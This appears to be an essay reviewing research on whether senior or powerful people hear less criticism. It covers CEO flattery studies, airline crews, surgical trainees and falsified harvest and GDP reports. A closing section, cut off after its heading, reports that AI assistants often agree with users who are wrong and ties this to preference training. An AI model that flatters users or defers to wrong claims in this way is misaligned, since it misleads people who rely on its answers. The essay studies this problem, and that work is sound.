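Counting criticisms wouldn't show whether senior people are less likely to be criticised for their mistakes, because they make more decisions that affect others. If a director makes ten bad decisions in a month and is criticised for four, while a clerk makes two and is criticised for one, the director receives four times as much criticism but for a smaller share of the mistakes (40 per cent against 50). It is hard to find out how many mistakes each person made. Companies could start with errors that auditors discover later, then search emails,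 meeting notes and written feedback to see whether anyone had pointed them out to the person responsible, and how plainly. They would still miss criticism made in informal conversation, which may be where people are frankest with their bosses.

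## Field studies of chief executives and the wealthy

Chief executives report only to a board of directors that meets from time to time. They also influence careers outside their companies, because other firms ask them to recommend people for board seats and senior jobs. If rank reduces criticism for anyone, it should for them. James Westphal, a business professor at the University of Michigan, and several groups of co-authors have surveyed American chief executives and the directors, managers, stock analysts and journalists who deal with them.

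### Who flatters a chief executive

*Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) is based on questionnaires sent in January 2001 to the chief executives of 1,350 randomly selected public companies with sales above $100 million. Of these executives, 572 replied. The researchers also surveyed people who might flatter the executives: their fellow board members and senior managers who had talked to them in the past year. Of this second group, 3,135 replied. The main analysis covers 451 chief executives who stayed in their jobs for at least three more years and whose directors answered later questions about turnover.

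The questionnaire asked people how many times in the past twelve months they had praised the chief executive more than they thought was deserved, or agreed with an opinion they didn't fully share. On strategic issues, they had exaggerated the executive's insight an average of 3.64 times and falsely agreed with the executive an average of 3.31 times. False agreement is clearly lost criticism, and a chief executive with 20 such colleagues would hear it about 66 times a year. The study doesn't report how often the same people disagreed openly, or how often they pretended to agree with someone junior, so it can't show what share of criticism was withheld or whether a less powerful person would have heard more.

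Flattery can also involve leaving things out. One manager told Park and colleagues about praising a chief executive for leading a company through a difficult period. The manager didn't mention to the chief executive that improving conditions in the industry might have been the main reason for the recovery.

Most of the potential flatterers worked at other companies, so the chief executive didn't set their pay. They could still hope the executive would recommend them for a board seat or membership of an exclusive club. A recommendation is more useful when it comes from a prestigious executive, so Park and colleagues expected such executives to attract more flattery. The researchers measured status by the number of company and charity boards the executive sat on, the stock ratings of those companies, attendance at elite universities and membership of prestigious clubs. Executives with higher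 status did receive more flattery, especially when the people around them had low status.

Status inference can't explain this result. People who assume that an eminent executive must be right would agree sincerely, but these people said they had exaggerated. The result fits the theories of dependence and incentives better, because the executives' status gave them power over other people's careers.

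Flattery from directors matters most because they are supposed to supervise the chief executive. In an interview with the Kellogg School of Management (2012), Stern said that directors still did not really challenge chief executives, even though more women and minorities had joined boards.

### From flattery to dismissal

Park and colleagues proposed that executives who are flattered a lot overestimate their own judgement, so when results are poor they blame the economy or the staff who carried out the plan. In their account, these executives keep the failing strategy, results stay poor and the board eventually dismisses them.

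The researchers asked the chief executives to compare their strategic judgement and leadership with those of other chief executives, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". Colleagues rated the executives on the same scale, and the researchers used the difference between the two ratings as their measure of overconfidence. They then used company records and some survey answers to see how much each firm changed its spending, debt and range of products over the next two years.

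| Link | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Executive's status and flattery received | 0.31 |
| Flattery received and overconfidence | 0.24 |
| Overconfidence and change in strategy | −0.26 |
| Flattery received and change in strategy | −0.29 |

These links are modest, with flattery accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in overconfidence (0.24²). The link between overconfidence and sticking to the same strategy was stronger at companies doing badly, as the theory predicts.

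The same survey measured both flattery and overconfidence, so it is uncertain which came first. Conceited executives may attract flattery because people can see that they enjoy it. Park and colleagues had ratings from two consecutive years for 313 of the executives, and flattery still predicted overconfidence after they controlled for each executive's overconfidence the year before and for narcissism, which they judged from public records. These checks make it less likely that conceit came first, but they can't rule it out.

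Overconfidence also seems to explain only a small part of the harm. Based on the simple correlations, an executive who received one standard deviation more flattery would be about 0.24 standard deviations more overconfident, and would therefore change strategy about 0.06 standard deviations less (0.24 × 0.26). That is roughly a fifth of the overall link between flattery and keeping the same strategy. Praise might also persuade executives that a particular plan is good without changing their opinion of themselves.

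Companies that changed their strategy less performed worse afterwards, and boards were more likely to dismiss chief executives whose companies performed badly. Combining all the stages, Park and colleagues estimated that at poorly performing firms, flattery one standard deviation above average raised a chief executive's risk of dismissal by 64 per cent. If boards would normally dismiss 10 in 100 such executives, they would dismiss about 16 in 100 of the more flattered ones.

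This effect is surprisingly large for a chain of modest links, even if the links are stronger at struggling firms. The statistical evidence is also much weaker for the complete chain than for its early stages. The finding that flattery is associated with overconfidence and with keeping the same strategy is better supported than the 64 per cent figure.

### Whether flattered executives hear less bad news

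Park and coauthors tested whether flattery kept chief executives from learning that their company was in trouble. They counted how often colleagues had given each executive negative information in the past year about matters such as the firm's performance, new competitors or outsiders' opinions of its leadership. Executives who received a lot of flattery heard about as much bad news as the others. If the rest of the theory is right, flattery did harm by changing how executives interpreted that news.

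However, people can report bad news about a company without criticizing the person who runs it. "Sales fell in the north" and "sales fell in the north because you closed the regional offices" would each count as one piece of negative information, but only the second tells the chief executive about a mistake. The colleagues who brought the news were often those who admitted to falsely agreeing about strategy. They may have accurately reported problems such as falling sales but kept quiet about the causes.

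Executives who asked for advice from people who weren't their friends, or whose careers had been in different fields, changed their strategy more. This fits Machiavelli's advice that rulers question a few chosen advisers, but executives already considering a change may also be more likely to seek such advice.

### Favours for analysts

Outside critics could provide the criticism that colleagues withhold. Stock analysts, for example, work for brokerage firms and advise investors on whether to buy a company's shares. They don't report to the company's chief executive, and when they downgrade its stock, they are saying publicly that its prospects have worsened.

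UT Austin News' *Business professors show that one good turn elicits better stock ratings* (2007) describes a survey by Westphal and the accounting professor Michael Clement. Of the analysts who answered, 63 per cent said top executives had done them favours. The most common was an introduction to a manager at another firm, followed by career advice and meetings with the analyst's clients. After a company reported poor results, analysts who had received at least two favours were half as likely to downgrade it as those who had received none. Favours also reduced the chance of a downgrade by 65 per cent after the company bought a business outside its main line of work, a move investors usually dislike.

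The further a company fell short of its earnings forecast, the more favours its executives did, which suggests they wanted something in return. They also punished analysts for downgrades by refusing to take their calls or answer their questions. An analyst who loses access to the company may do the job less well, so executives can threaten analysts without controlling their pay.

Some of the favoured analysts may have stayed positive because closer contact with executives gave them better information. Westphal and Clement controlled for how much each analyst socialised with executives, but checking whether the favoured analysts' ratings were less accurate would be a stronger test. The surveys also date from 2000 to 2004, as the International Business Times points out, and analysts might answer differently now.

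Mao and Song (2021) studied brokerage firms that rely on larger banks to invite them to help sell new shares. They used analysts' published forecasts and recommendations, which don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. Analysts at these firms were slow to release bad news about the larger banks' clients, even though their own firms earned no fees from those clients. When analysts did release bad news promptly, the larger banks temporarily retaliated. Because the pressure came from banks rather than chief executives, these findings support the general idea that dependence delays criticism, but not the specific claim about executives' favours.

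### Favours for journalists

Westphal and Deephouse (2011), in *Avoiding Bad Press*, found that chief executives also tend to ingratiate themselves with journalists after announcing low earnings, and that these journalists then write more positively about the company. Executives also limit or cut off contact with journalists who write negative reports, which discourages other journalists from writing them. Flattery usually goes to the more powerful person, but here executives flatter journalists because journalists can damage their reputations. Journalists also need executives as sources, so the executive has the advantage when a journalist can't easily find another one.

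Westphal, Park and colleagues (2012), in *Helping Other CEOs Avoid Bad Press*, found that chief executives defend one another to journalists, so a journalist who asks the head of another company for an opinion doesn't always get an independent one. In one of their interviews, the head of a food processing company recalled announcing disappointing earnings in 1997. The head of a large food retailer told a reporter that the food processor's strategy was good and that difficult conditions in the industry were largely to blame. Just over a year later, the retailer had disappointing earnings too, and the head of the food processor felt obliged to return the favour.

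Executives also helped colleagues who had never helped them, either because someone else had once defended the helper or because the colleague had defended others. Westphal and colleagues argue that journalists find this kind of support more convincing than an executive's own excuses, since the speaker seems to have nothing to gain. Journalists who write about a company's earnings prefer sources from its industry, who know the most about it but are the most likely to owe each other favours.

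The excuses may be true, since companies do suffer from rising costs and falling demand, and another chief executive may recognise this sooner than a reporter would. But a reader who treats such a comment as independent makes the same mistake as an editor who counts a laureate's reputation twice.

### Flatterers who talk to reporters

Some managers criticize their chief executive to journalists rather than to the executive. Keeves, Westphal and McDonald (2017), in *Those Closest Wield the Sharpest Knife*, surveyed chief executives, their senior managers and the journalists who spoke to them. The more managers flattered the chief executive, the more likely they were to resent the executive and speak badly of them to journalists.

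The researchers explain why in a summary for the LSE business blog. Most people like to think of themselves as honest and independent, and want to succeed through talent. Flattering the boss conflicts with all of this, and managers blame the boss for making them do it. In the Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned*, Westphal said that people find flattery "at some level, demeaning".

According to Quartz's *Employees who flatter their bosses are more likely to resent them*, the study covered 3,895 relationships between a chief executive and a manager. When a manager's flattery was one standard deviation higher, their resentment was 1.5 to 2 points higher on a five-point scale, and this nearly doubled their criticism of the executive to journalists. White male managers were especially likely to resent and disparage chief executives who were women or members of racial minorities.

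The figure for resentment is implausibly large. If it applied across the usual range, managers one standard deviation above the average for flattery would differ in resentment from those one standard deviation below it by 3 to 4 points. The scale runs from 1 to 5, so the largest possible difference is 4 points. The direction of the result is more credible than its size.

These managers' criticism went to the wrong person, which is one of the four points at which criticism can fail. It may also have been worse criticism, because a manager who wants to hurt the chief executive has no reason to be fair. The study doesn't establish whether the remarks were accurate. Even accurate remarks would be hard for the executive to learn from, because journalists usually keep their sources' names secret and the executive is unlikely to suspect a manager who praises the strategy every week.

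An executive can therefore get less correction in private while getting more criticism in public. Suppose a manager thinks an acquisition is too expensive. If she says so before the deal, the chief executive can still renegotiate. If she instead praises the deal and later tells a reporter that the board had to rescue it, the chief executive gets a hostile article after the company has already paid.

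High status may offer limited protection against public failure. Park and colleagues found that boards were less likely to dismiss high-status chief executives, but that this advantage shrank when the company performed badly. One chief executive interviewed by Westphal and colleagues thought the media naturally blame the person in charge for disappointing earnings. If that is right, prominent executives can receive too little criticism for their own decisions and too much for events they didn't control.

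Hostile press coverage may not change executives' minds either. In Park and colleagues' data, favourable coverage at first appeared to make executives stick to their strategy, but the effect disappeared after accounting for flattery from colleagues. The researchers suggest that executives respect the opinions of other executives and directors more than those of journalists. If executives also discount journalists' criticism, press coverage can't replace frank criticism from directors.

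### One group's surveys

Westphal co-wrote all of these studies except Mao and Song's, and his five rely on surveys that he and his colleagues ran. These five support one another less than studies by separate teams would, because a flaw in how the group recruits people or words its questions could affect all of them.

To check their survey's measure of flattery, Park et al. compared chief executives' answers with those of the executives' colleagues. Agreement averaged 0.84, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. This is puzzlingly high for two people recalling a year of passing remarks, especially as the questions differed. On one question, chief executives counted all compliments on their strategic insight, while colleagues counted only those that exaggerated it. The answers could match this closely if nearly every compliment was an exaggeration, but that would itself be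 a striking finding.

The surveys also have strengths. More than 40 per cent of the chief executives replied to Park and colleagues, who found no sign that differences between those who replied and those who didn't affected the results. The later stages of their study used company accounts and press reports as well as questionnaires. The strongest independent support would come from a different team recording boardroom conversations instead of asking people to remember them.

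### Wealth and school rules

Chief executives of large companies are usually rich as well as powerful and respected, so these studies can't separate the effects of wealth from those of the job. There is little direct evidence on wealth. A convincing study would compare how people respond to the same mistake by a rich person and by someone of ordinary means, when neither has authority over them. The closest studies of schools and hospitals measure other things that often accompany money, such as education or connections.

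In *Avoiding Us versus Them*, Calarco (2020) studied homework rules at a state primary school she calls Maplewood, outside a large city in the eastern United States. She followed a group of children from third to fifth grade between 2008 and 2010, visiting at least twice a week. She also interviewed 14 teachers and administrators, 24 parents and 21 children, and examined school records.

Teachers wanted to enforce the rules, but they worried about conflict with "helicopter" parents, who watch over their children's schooling and step in when there is a problem. They often excused the children of well-educated white helicopter parents. White children from less privileged families were rarely excused, because their parents seldom had the resources to be so involved. This contributed to differences in how teachers punished and assessed the children.

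A teacher who punishes a child for missing homework is bluntly criticising the child's conduct. The Society Pages gives an example from a fourth-grade teacher, whom Calarco calls Ms. Russo. When a boy called Edward forgot his homework, she told his mother that he would have to stay in at break. His mother copied the head teacher into her reply. The email is a small threat, but it shows teachers that enforcing the rule could get them into trouble.

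Teachers have power over nine-year-olds, but Maplewood depended on its privileged families for tax revenue, donations, volunteer work and its reputation as a good school. In Emerson's terms, that dependence gave the parents power over the school, even without formal authority.

According to the Council on Contemporary Families' *New From CCF! When “Helicopters” Go to School*, some teachers bent the rules willingly rather than out of fear. They reasoned that children whose parents weren't highly involved hadn't earned special consideration. Other teachers felt they had no choice.

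The study covers one school in detail, where three quarters of the pupils came from privileged families. Calarco classified families by the parents' education and occupation, not by wealth. Involvement seems to have mattered as much as privilege. A rich parent who never volunteered, donated or sent emails might have had little influence.

### Doctors and important patients

Doctors sometimes have to contradict their patients, for instance by telling them that they don't need a scan or are well enough to go home. *Perceived Safety and Value of Inpatient “Very Important Person” Services* (Allen-Dicker, Auerbach and Herzig, 2017) asked doctors at eight American hospitals whether they found this harder with important patients. It defined them as patients who receive extras such as luxury rooms or a special menu, which some hospitals reserve for people with close financial, social or professional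 ties to the hospital.

Among the 72 doctors who answered these questions and whose hospitals offered such services, 63 per cent had felt pressure from an important patient or the patient's family to order tests or treatments that the doctor thought unnecessary. Thirty-six per cent had felt such pressure from other hospital staff. Fifty-six per cent said they were more likely to agree to an unnecessary request from an important patient than from an average one.

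The researchers also asked doctors about an imaginary patient with pneumonia who was connected to the hospital's board of trustees. The patient was well enough to leave but worried about going home. Among doctors at hospitals with special services, 56 per cent would have kept the patient in, compared with 24 per cent of the other doctors. Of all the doctors who would have kept the patient in, 61 per cent gave the connection to the board as a reason and 79 per cent gave the patient's worries. Only 15 per cent had medical concerns of their own.

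In a second case, the family of an important patient with a blood clot in the lung wanted extra tests and consultations. About a fifth of the doctors would have ordered them, and here the two groups of hospitals didn't clearly differ.

Neither case had a version with an ordinary patient, so it is unclear how many doctors would have given in to any anxious patient. The doctors were also predicting their own behaviour, and fewer than half of those contacted completed the survey. Still, they had little reason to invent a professional failing. Their answers suggest that important patients can get treatment they don't need because nobody tells them it is unnecessary. Most of the doctors (78 per cent) thought important patients' care was as safe as other patients', but 17 per cent thought it was worse and only 6 per cent thought it was better.

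### When rank brings better care

The effects of power look more favourable for patients in records from American military hospitals. Doctors and patients there both have military ranks, and emergency departments assign patients to doctors roughly in the order they arrive, so a captain may be treated by a lieutenant one day and a major the next. *How Power Shapes Behavior* (Schwab and Singh, 2023) used 1.5 million such visits to compare patients of the same rank who did and did not outrank their doctor. This avoids the usual problem that senior people differ from junior ones in age, health and many other ways.

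The two researchers published their final results in the journal *Science* in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *What military doctors can teach us about power in the United States* (2024), doctors put 3.6 per cent more effort into patients who outranked them. Their 2023 working paper had reported 2.5 per cent. Patients who outranked their doctor were also 15 per cent less likely to need hospital admission in the next 30 days.

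Schwab and Singh tested whether the effect arose because lower-ranking doctors were more thorough. It remained when they adjusted for the average care that doctors of each rank provided, and when they compared the same doctors before and after promotion. They also found that doctors put about 1 per cent more effort into treating recently promoted patients than patients who were about to be promoted.

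While a doctor was also treating someone of higher rank, lower-ranking patients received 1.9 per cent less effort, and their risk of returning to the emergency department or needing admission rose by 3.4 per cent. In the Army Times' *Military doctors treat higher ranking patients better, study says* (2024), Schwab said it was good that the difference was "not huge". A difference of a few per cent is hard to notice in one emergency department, but it can affect many people across a large health system.

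Schwab and Singh also tried to separate power from status. Retired officers keep their rank as a mark of respect but no longer have authority over anyone. Up to five years after these officers retired, doctors still put more effort into treating those who outranked them, which suggests that respect mattered more than fear. Retired officers may still know people who can make trouble for a young doctor, but they should have much less influence than officers still in command.

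Who wanted the extra care may explain why these results seem to conflict with the survey of important patients, in which such care was often unnecessary. The doctors in the survey were describing requests they thought were medically pointless, whereas many of the military doctors may have decided for themselves to look more carefully. People can benefit from a doctor's extra attention and still be harmed by the doctor's reluctance to refuse their requests.

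The military records show how much effort doctors made, such as how many tests they ordered, but not how frankly they spoke, such as whether they told a colonel to drink less. The records also count opioid prescriptions as a form of care, and patients who outranked their doctor received more of them. Some of those patients may have been in pain that a less attentive doctor would have missed, but others may have asked for opioids that a higher-ranking doctor would have refused.

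## Evidence from aviation, surgery and government

Records from airlines, hospitals and governments sometimes show where somebody should have given a warning. Investigators can play back a cockpit recording, and historians can compare a harvest report with the famine that followed. The stakes are also much higher than in a laboratory game about coins in a jar. But many of these records exist only because something went wrong, so they are a biased sample of what people say to their superiors.

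### Who was flying when airliners crashed

An airliner usually has a captain, who is in command, and a first officer. They take turns at the controls, and whoever isn't flying is supposed to watch for the other's mistakes and challenge them. If first officers find this harder than captains do, more accidents should happen when the captain is flying.

In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 that it had investigated in depth and blamed at least partly on the crew. The captain was flying in 30 of them (81 per cent), although captains fly only about half of all flights.

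Captains may fly the harder legs. They often take the controls in bad weather, and they usually steer on the ground because the steering lever is next to their seat. The NTSB therefore set aside 22 accidents in which the weather, a taxiing mistake or a captain taking over might have explained who was flying. The captain was still flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If the two pilots had been equally likely to be flying, the captain would have been flying in 13 or more of the 15 about four times in a thousand.

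Silent first officers are only one possible reason why captains were flying in such a high proportion of the accidents. In a simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, captains took longer to make decisions when they were flying, so they may also make worse decisions then. First officers also have less experience, and more than half of those in the accidents were in their first year in the job. Some may have missed errors that a captain would have spotted. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the high proportion of captains.

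The study counted 302 errors in the 37 accidents, and 70 of them were failures to notice or challenge somebody else's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the accidents. The figures don't show that first officers usually keep quiet, because a first officer who catches 99 of a captain's dangerous errors and misses the hundredth may appear in the accident files only for the hundredth.

In the same files, captains look little better at catching errors. First officers were responsible for 54 of the 70 failures and flight engineers for 6, which leaves 10 for captains. First officers had the job of monitoring in 30 accidents and captains in 7, so first officers averaged roughly 1.8 failures per accident and captains 1.4. Because the files cover only accidents, they can't show how often either group catches errors on ordinary flights. A Flight Safety Foundation article describes better evidence,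 from observers who sat in on 60 ordinary flights and recorded the crews' errors and monitoring.

The type of error may matter as much as rank. The NTSB recorded a failure to challenge for 28 of the 51 bad tactical decisions (55 per cent), such as continuing an unstable landing approach, but for only 11 of the 73 procedural errors (15 per cent), such as skipping a checklist. The NTSB suggests that a first officer can easily point out a forgotten switch, whereas questioning a decision may look like a challenge to the captain's authority. White undergraduates in Harber's experiment similarly criticised a Black student's grammar but were lenient about the argument. However, captains made 49 of the 51 tactical errors, so the files don't show whether the type of error or the captain's rank made challenges less common.

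The pilots were also more likely than usual to be flying together for the first time. This was the case in seven of the 16 accidents for which the information was available, while the board estimated that such flights made up between 3 and 11 per cent of all flights at four airlines. This fits the idea that people speak more plainly to those they know, but strangers may also coordinate badly for other reasons.

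The biggest gap in the accident files is that they don't show whether a pilot who said nothing had noticed the error, since the recording would be the same either way.

### The same mistake, with the ranks reversed

Written scenarios avoid this problem, because the researcher tells every pilot what the mistake is. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, gave short descriptions of eight incidents to 69 captains and 88 first officers from three American airlines. In one, a colleague is flying towards a thunderstorm. Captains read that the first officer was at the controls, and first officers read that the captain was. Each pilot then wrote down exactly what they would say.

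Captains mostly gave commands, such as "Turn 30° right." First officers mostly hinted, with remarks such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean", which mentions the radar echo but not what to do about it. Fischer reports in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* that captains used commands about three times as often as first officers did, and that first officers hinted three times as often as captains did.

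Captains and first officers both became more direct when the situation was more dangerous. Commands rose from 47 to 63 per cent of the captains' requests. Among first officers, the share of direct requests, including suggestions such as "Let's go around the weather", rose from 24 to 47 per cent. Hints were still the first officers' most common choice.

The politeness formula implies that people soften a correction more when the mistake is more embarrassing. When there was little danger, first officers did the opposite and were more direct about a captain's serious errors than about small oversights. They hinted more about embarrassing errors only when the danger was high. If real crews do the same, captains may get the vaguest warnings about their worst mistakes when the danger is high and they most need clarity.

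The researchers also tested 376 pilots from three European countries. Captains were again more direct than first officers, but the difference was smaller than in the United States. This was unexpected because earlier surveys of pilots' attitudes had found American crews less hierarchical than European ones. People's opinions about whether juniors should question a captain may therefore be a poor guide to what they would say. In a smaller comparison of male and female American pilots, rank predicted how direct they were, but sex did not.

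These results agree with the laboratory finding that people soften criticism, and add good evidence that softening depends on who outranks whom. They can't show how often first officers say nothing, because every pilot was told to write something. The answers were also only first attempts, and a first officer whose hint fails may well try again more bluntly.

Hinting isn't necessarily a mistake. When Fischer and Orasanu asked 63 pilots to rate the different wordings, captains rated hints from a first officer as more effective than commands. But the researchers had defined an effective remark as one that suits the problem and keeps a good atmosphere, which favors tactful wording. Captains and first officers also gave high ratings to statements such as "I think we need to deviate right about now", which names the action without commanding it.

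### Running out of fuel over Portland

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when the crew noticed a problem with the landing gear. The captain entered a holding pattern and worked on the problem for an hour. According to the encyclopedia article *Crew resource management*, he ignored repeated hints from the first officer and the flight engineer that fuel was running low. He realized the fuel was running out only when the engines began to flame out, and the aircraft crash-landed.

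The NTSB's study includes this accident. In a passage that appears to describe it, the board says that the captain failed to relate the remaining fuel to the aircraft's time and distance from the airport, and that the first officer voiced his concern about the remaining time too late.

A crew member who tells the captain only how much fuel is left may fail to warn him how little time is left. In an invented example, an aircraft has 6,000 pounds of fuel, burns 200 pounds a minute and is 15 minutes from the runway. "We're down to six thousand" is true, but the captain has to work out that the fuel will last 30 minutes, subtract 15 and realise that the crew must turn for the airport within 15 minutes. A captain who is thinking about landing gear may hear the number and never do the sum. He wouldn't need to do it if the crew member said, "We have to turn for the airport within 15 minutes or we'll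 run out."

It is also hard to know when to object. A pilot can nearly always turn back a minute later, but eventually it is too late. The NTSB notes that a colleague's failure to act gives no clear signal of when to object, so people wait, hoping the colleague will correct it.

The crash of Flight 173 vividly illustrates softened criticism, but one crash can't show how dangerous hints are. Captains presumably act on hints during many flights that land safely. Anyone who knows how Flight 173 ended will also hear a warning in remarks that may have sounded routine at the time.

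### Training crews to speak up

Crew resource management (CRM) trains crews to use all the information and people available to them. Captains learn to invite and accept input, and junior pilots learn to ask questions and to argue for what they think is safest even if it causes conflict. In 1993, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued guidelines recommending introductory classes, regular simulator practice with feedback, and reinforcement from instructors and managers.

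In 1994, the NTSB called for this training to be compulsory. It also proposed that the pilot flying the simulator should sometimes make a mistake on purpose, so that the other pilot could practise challenging it. Airlines that kept the results would have data very similar to those from the experiment with the planted error, but from real captains and first officers who know each other's rank.

It is difficult to tell from accident rates whether crew resource management training works. Passenger deaths on American airlines fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, but the training was still voluntary then, and aircraft and air traffic control were also changing. Researchers have therefore often measured attitudes, which are easier to improve than behaviour. Research by NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration found that attitudes tended to return to their earlier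 level without refresher training.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Perkins analysed data from 1,600 experienced pilots at an American airline for a doctoral dissertation, and concluded that advanced training in interpersonal skills makes pilots less likely to silence themselves. Medicine borrowed the idea of such training from aviation. *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) reports a randomised experiment that tested a workshop for anaesthetists and found no improvement in how they spoke up during a simulated operation.

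CRM has not solved the problem in aviation either. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a 2009 crash, after CRM training had become compulsory, in which the crew was struggling with uneven wing flaps and the first officer did not press the captain about his decision to continue the approach. The accident board called for role-playing exercises to teach first officers to be assertive and captains to support them.

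Training only the junior person may not be enough if the senior person makes it clear that questions are unwelcome.

### The surgeon's manner

In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues tested how much the senior person's manner matters. They taught 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it in keyhole surgery. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube.

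The researchers decided at random how the surgeon would behave. The surgeon was encouraging with 28 students, making remarks such as "Your opinion is important," and discouraging with the other 27, saying, "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later, the surgeon told every student to cut without burning. The researchers counted a student as speaking up if the student questioned the instruction and did not cut.

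Of the encouraged students, 23 (82 per cent) spoke up, compared with 8 (30 per cent) of the discouraged ones. The difference, 52 percentage points, is much larger than most of the effects in the experiments on power and unusually easy to interpret. The researchers planted the error and had taught the students the right procedure, so few can have stayed silent because they saw nothing wrong. Some may still have assumed that an experienced surgeon had a reason to skip a step. But the surgeon was equally senior in both groups, so respect for seniority can't explain why one group spoke up so much more.

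The trial can't show how students react to a surgeon who neither encourages nor discourages questions, because it had no such group. If 75 per cent would have spoken up anyway, discouragement caused most of the difference, whereas if only 35 per cent would have, encouragement did. The discouraging surgeon also ordered students to save their questions, so some may have kept quiet out of obedience rather than fear. No patient was at risk in the simulator, which may also have made it easier to keep quiet.

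The surgeon's rank never varied either, so the trial shows that a senior person's manner matters, but not that seniority itself silences anyone. Murphy's *To err is human. To speak up?*, written for the American Medical Association, describes a study that does provide evidence of this. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, were much less likely to speak up about unprofessional behaviour by a senior doctor than by a nurse or another resident. Those who do speak up may be indirect, much like first officers. Most of the 18 surgical residents interviewed for *Young surgeons on speaking up* (2016) put their concerns to supervisors as questions.

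Five of the 28 students whom the surgeon had encouraged to speak up still did not. Such encouragement helps a great deal, but even after it, a student's silence doesn't prove that everything is fine.

### Harvest reports in the Great Leap Forward

Government officials may use false statistics to deceive the ruler, who then makes decisions based on bad information. Or the ruler may know the truth and have officials deceive the public, lenders or other countries. The published figures can look identical, but only in the first case is a powerful person hearing too little criticism.

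China's Great Leap Forward seems to have been mainly the first kind. In 1958, Mao Zedong began a campaign to transform farming and industry within a few years. The central government gave most counties targets for grain yields, all of them unrealistically high according to *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2017). A local official who honestly reported an ordinary harvest was therefore implying that either they or Mao's policy had failed.

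Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, found that local officials competed to exaggerate crop yields to suit Mao's wishful thinking. The central government failed to recognise the widespread famine and organised systematic relief only two years after it began.

Exaggerating the grain harvest was dangerous because the state based its share on the reported figure. If a village harvested 100 tonnes and the state took 30 per cent, the village would keep 70. If officials reported 200 tonnes instead, the state would take 60 and leave 40. The officials would look successful and the government would believe it had grain to spare, while the villagers went hungry.

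False reports were only one cause of the famine. Grain output also collapsed, partly because peasants had less reason to work. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) attributes the disaster to a failure of central planning, encouraged by unrealistic expectations. Mao and his colleagues set those expectations, so they helped to create the reports that misled them. These officials had been told in writing what their leaders thought, unlike the subordinates in Prendergast's yes-men model, who have to guess.

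Emerson's theory of dependence suggests that the officials with the most to gain from their superiors should have behaved worst. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) reported that provinces took more grain from the peasants when their leader was an alternate member of the party's Central Committee, who could still hope to become a full member. However, the journal has since issued an expression of concern about the paper, because the study contained errors and the original data are unavailable.

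Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared officials who ranked close to the dividing line between full and alternate members and again found a difference in how much grain they took. This is better evidence that ambition made officials zealous than that it made them lie, because a leader could take too much grain while reporting the harvest accurately.

Even the evidence on inflated yields mostly illustrates the theory rather than testing it. It shows that subordinates misled a very powerful ruler, with terrible results, but not that they would have been honest with a weaker one. Researchers have to compare governments with stronger and weaker rulers to test that.

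### Growth figures and night-time light

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) used satellite records of night-time light to check governments' official figures for growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. Night-time light tends to increase with economic activity and is hard to fake.

The method compares how much reported GDP rises for a given increase in light. Suppose that when light increases by 10 per cent, democracies report 2 per cent more GDP and autocracies report 2.7 per cent more. If light follows real activity equally well in both, autocracies are overstating their growth by 35 per cent (2.7 ÷ 2 = 1.35). The 10 per cent is invented, but 35 per cent is Martinez's main estimate, from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. After 20 years, an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is 49 per cent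 larger, but if its government reports 2.7 per cent a year, it appears 70 per cent larger.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that light tracks economic activity equally well under both kinds of government. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) shows that the measured relationship depends on an area's size and on how unevenly activity is spread within it. In Indonesia, for example, the relationship changes when researchers switch from districts to provinces. If autocracies tend to concentrate their economies in fewer places than democracies, part of the 35 per cent could be due to geography rather than dishonesty.

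*Lost in Translation?* (2025), a critical review of this kind of research, explains that older satellites produced blurred images and could not distinguish very bright city centres from dimmer suburbs. These faults matter less for the national totals Martinez used than for small areas.

The pattern of the exaggeration makes deliberate manipulation more plausible. Martinez found that the gap between autocracies and democracies was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate or fewer constraints on doing so, and that it remained after accounting for many differences between countries. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he adds that autocracies exaggerate public investment and government spending, which no outsider can verify, but not trade figures, which other countries can check against their own.

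This still doesn't show who is deceiving whom. A finance ministry inflating figures on the ruler's orders would leave the trade statistics alone, but so would frightened officials hiding a recession from the ruler. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, the Soviet Union executed the civil servants who ran its 1937 census because the results were unsatisfactory. After that, a statistician would have had good reason to deceive the government as well as the public.

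Figures from within one country can come closer to measuring what officials tell their superiors. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) examined Chinese cities, whose leaders answer to higher levels of government. One of its measures compares each city's rank for reported GDP with its rank for night-time light. A city that is 25th for GDP but 40th for light scores 15, which suggests exaggeration. Officials exaggerated less in cities where social media articles about GDP contained specific economic data, but articles without such data were not associated with less exaggeration. Outside scrutiny may therefore keep reports honest even when local officials depend on their superiors for promotion, although officials who report more honestly may also be more willing to let people publish data.

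Some rulers know that their officials exaggerate. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, reportedly admitted that the country's GDP figures were unreliable. A leader who distrusts the official figures still needs another way to find the true ones.

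## Why AI assistants defer to their users

AI assistants often agree with users who are wrong, so a leader who has stopped trusting officials' reports may not get franker answers from an assistant, even though it has no promotion to gain. The leading explanation for this deference is preference training, which can turn raters' slight preference for flattery into a strong habit. The same training can strengthen candour if raters prefer it.

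### From raters' choices to a model's answers

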